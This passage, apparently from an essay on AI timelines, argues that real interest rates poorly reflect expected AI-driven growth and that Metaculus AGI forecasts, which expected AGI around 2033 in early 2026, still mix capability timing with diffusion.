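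Real interest rates are also a noisy measure of expected growth. They respond to government borrowing and central banks, and AI companies could push them up by borrowing for data centres even if the boom never came. Fear of a catastrophe could also raise them, since people who doubt they have a future save less. A small chance of faster growth, meanwhile, would barely move them. If investors saw a 14% chance of one extra percentage point of growth, roughly as the economists in Karger and colleagues' survey did, the rate in this example would rise by only 0.14 points.

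To separate late capability from slow diffusion, we would need another forecast that depends on capability alone. Technology companies' spending on AI isn't such a forecast, because it pays off only if the AI works and customers buy it. A forecasting platform comes closer, because its users can predict when AI will pass a particular test. According to Sarma and colleagues, forecasters on Metaculus in early 2026 expected AGI in about 2033. But Metaculus's criteria are easier to meet than many definitions of AGI, so a gap measured from that date would still include years in which AI couldn't do the whole job.
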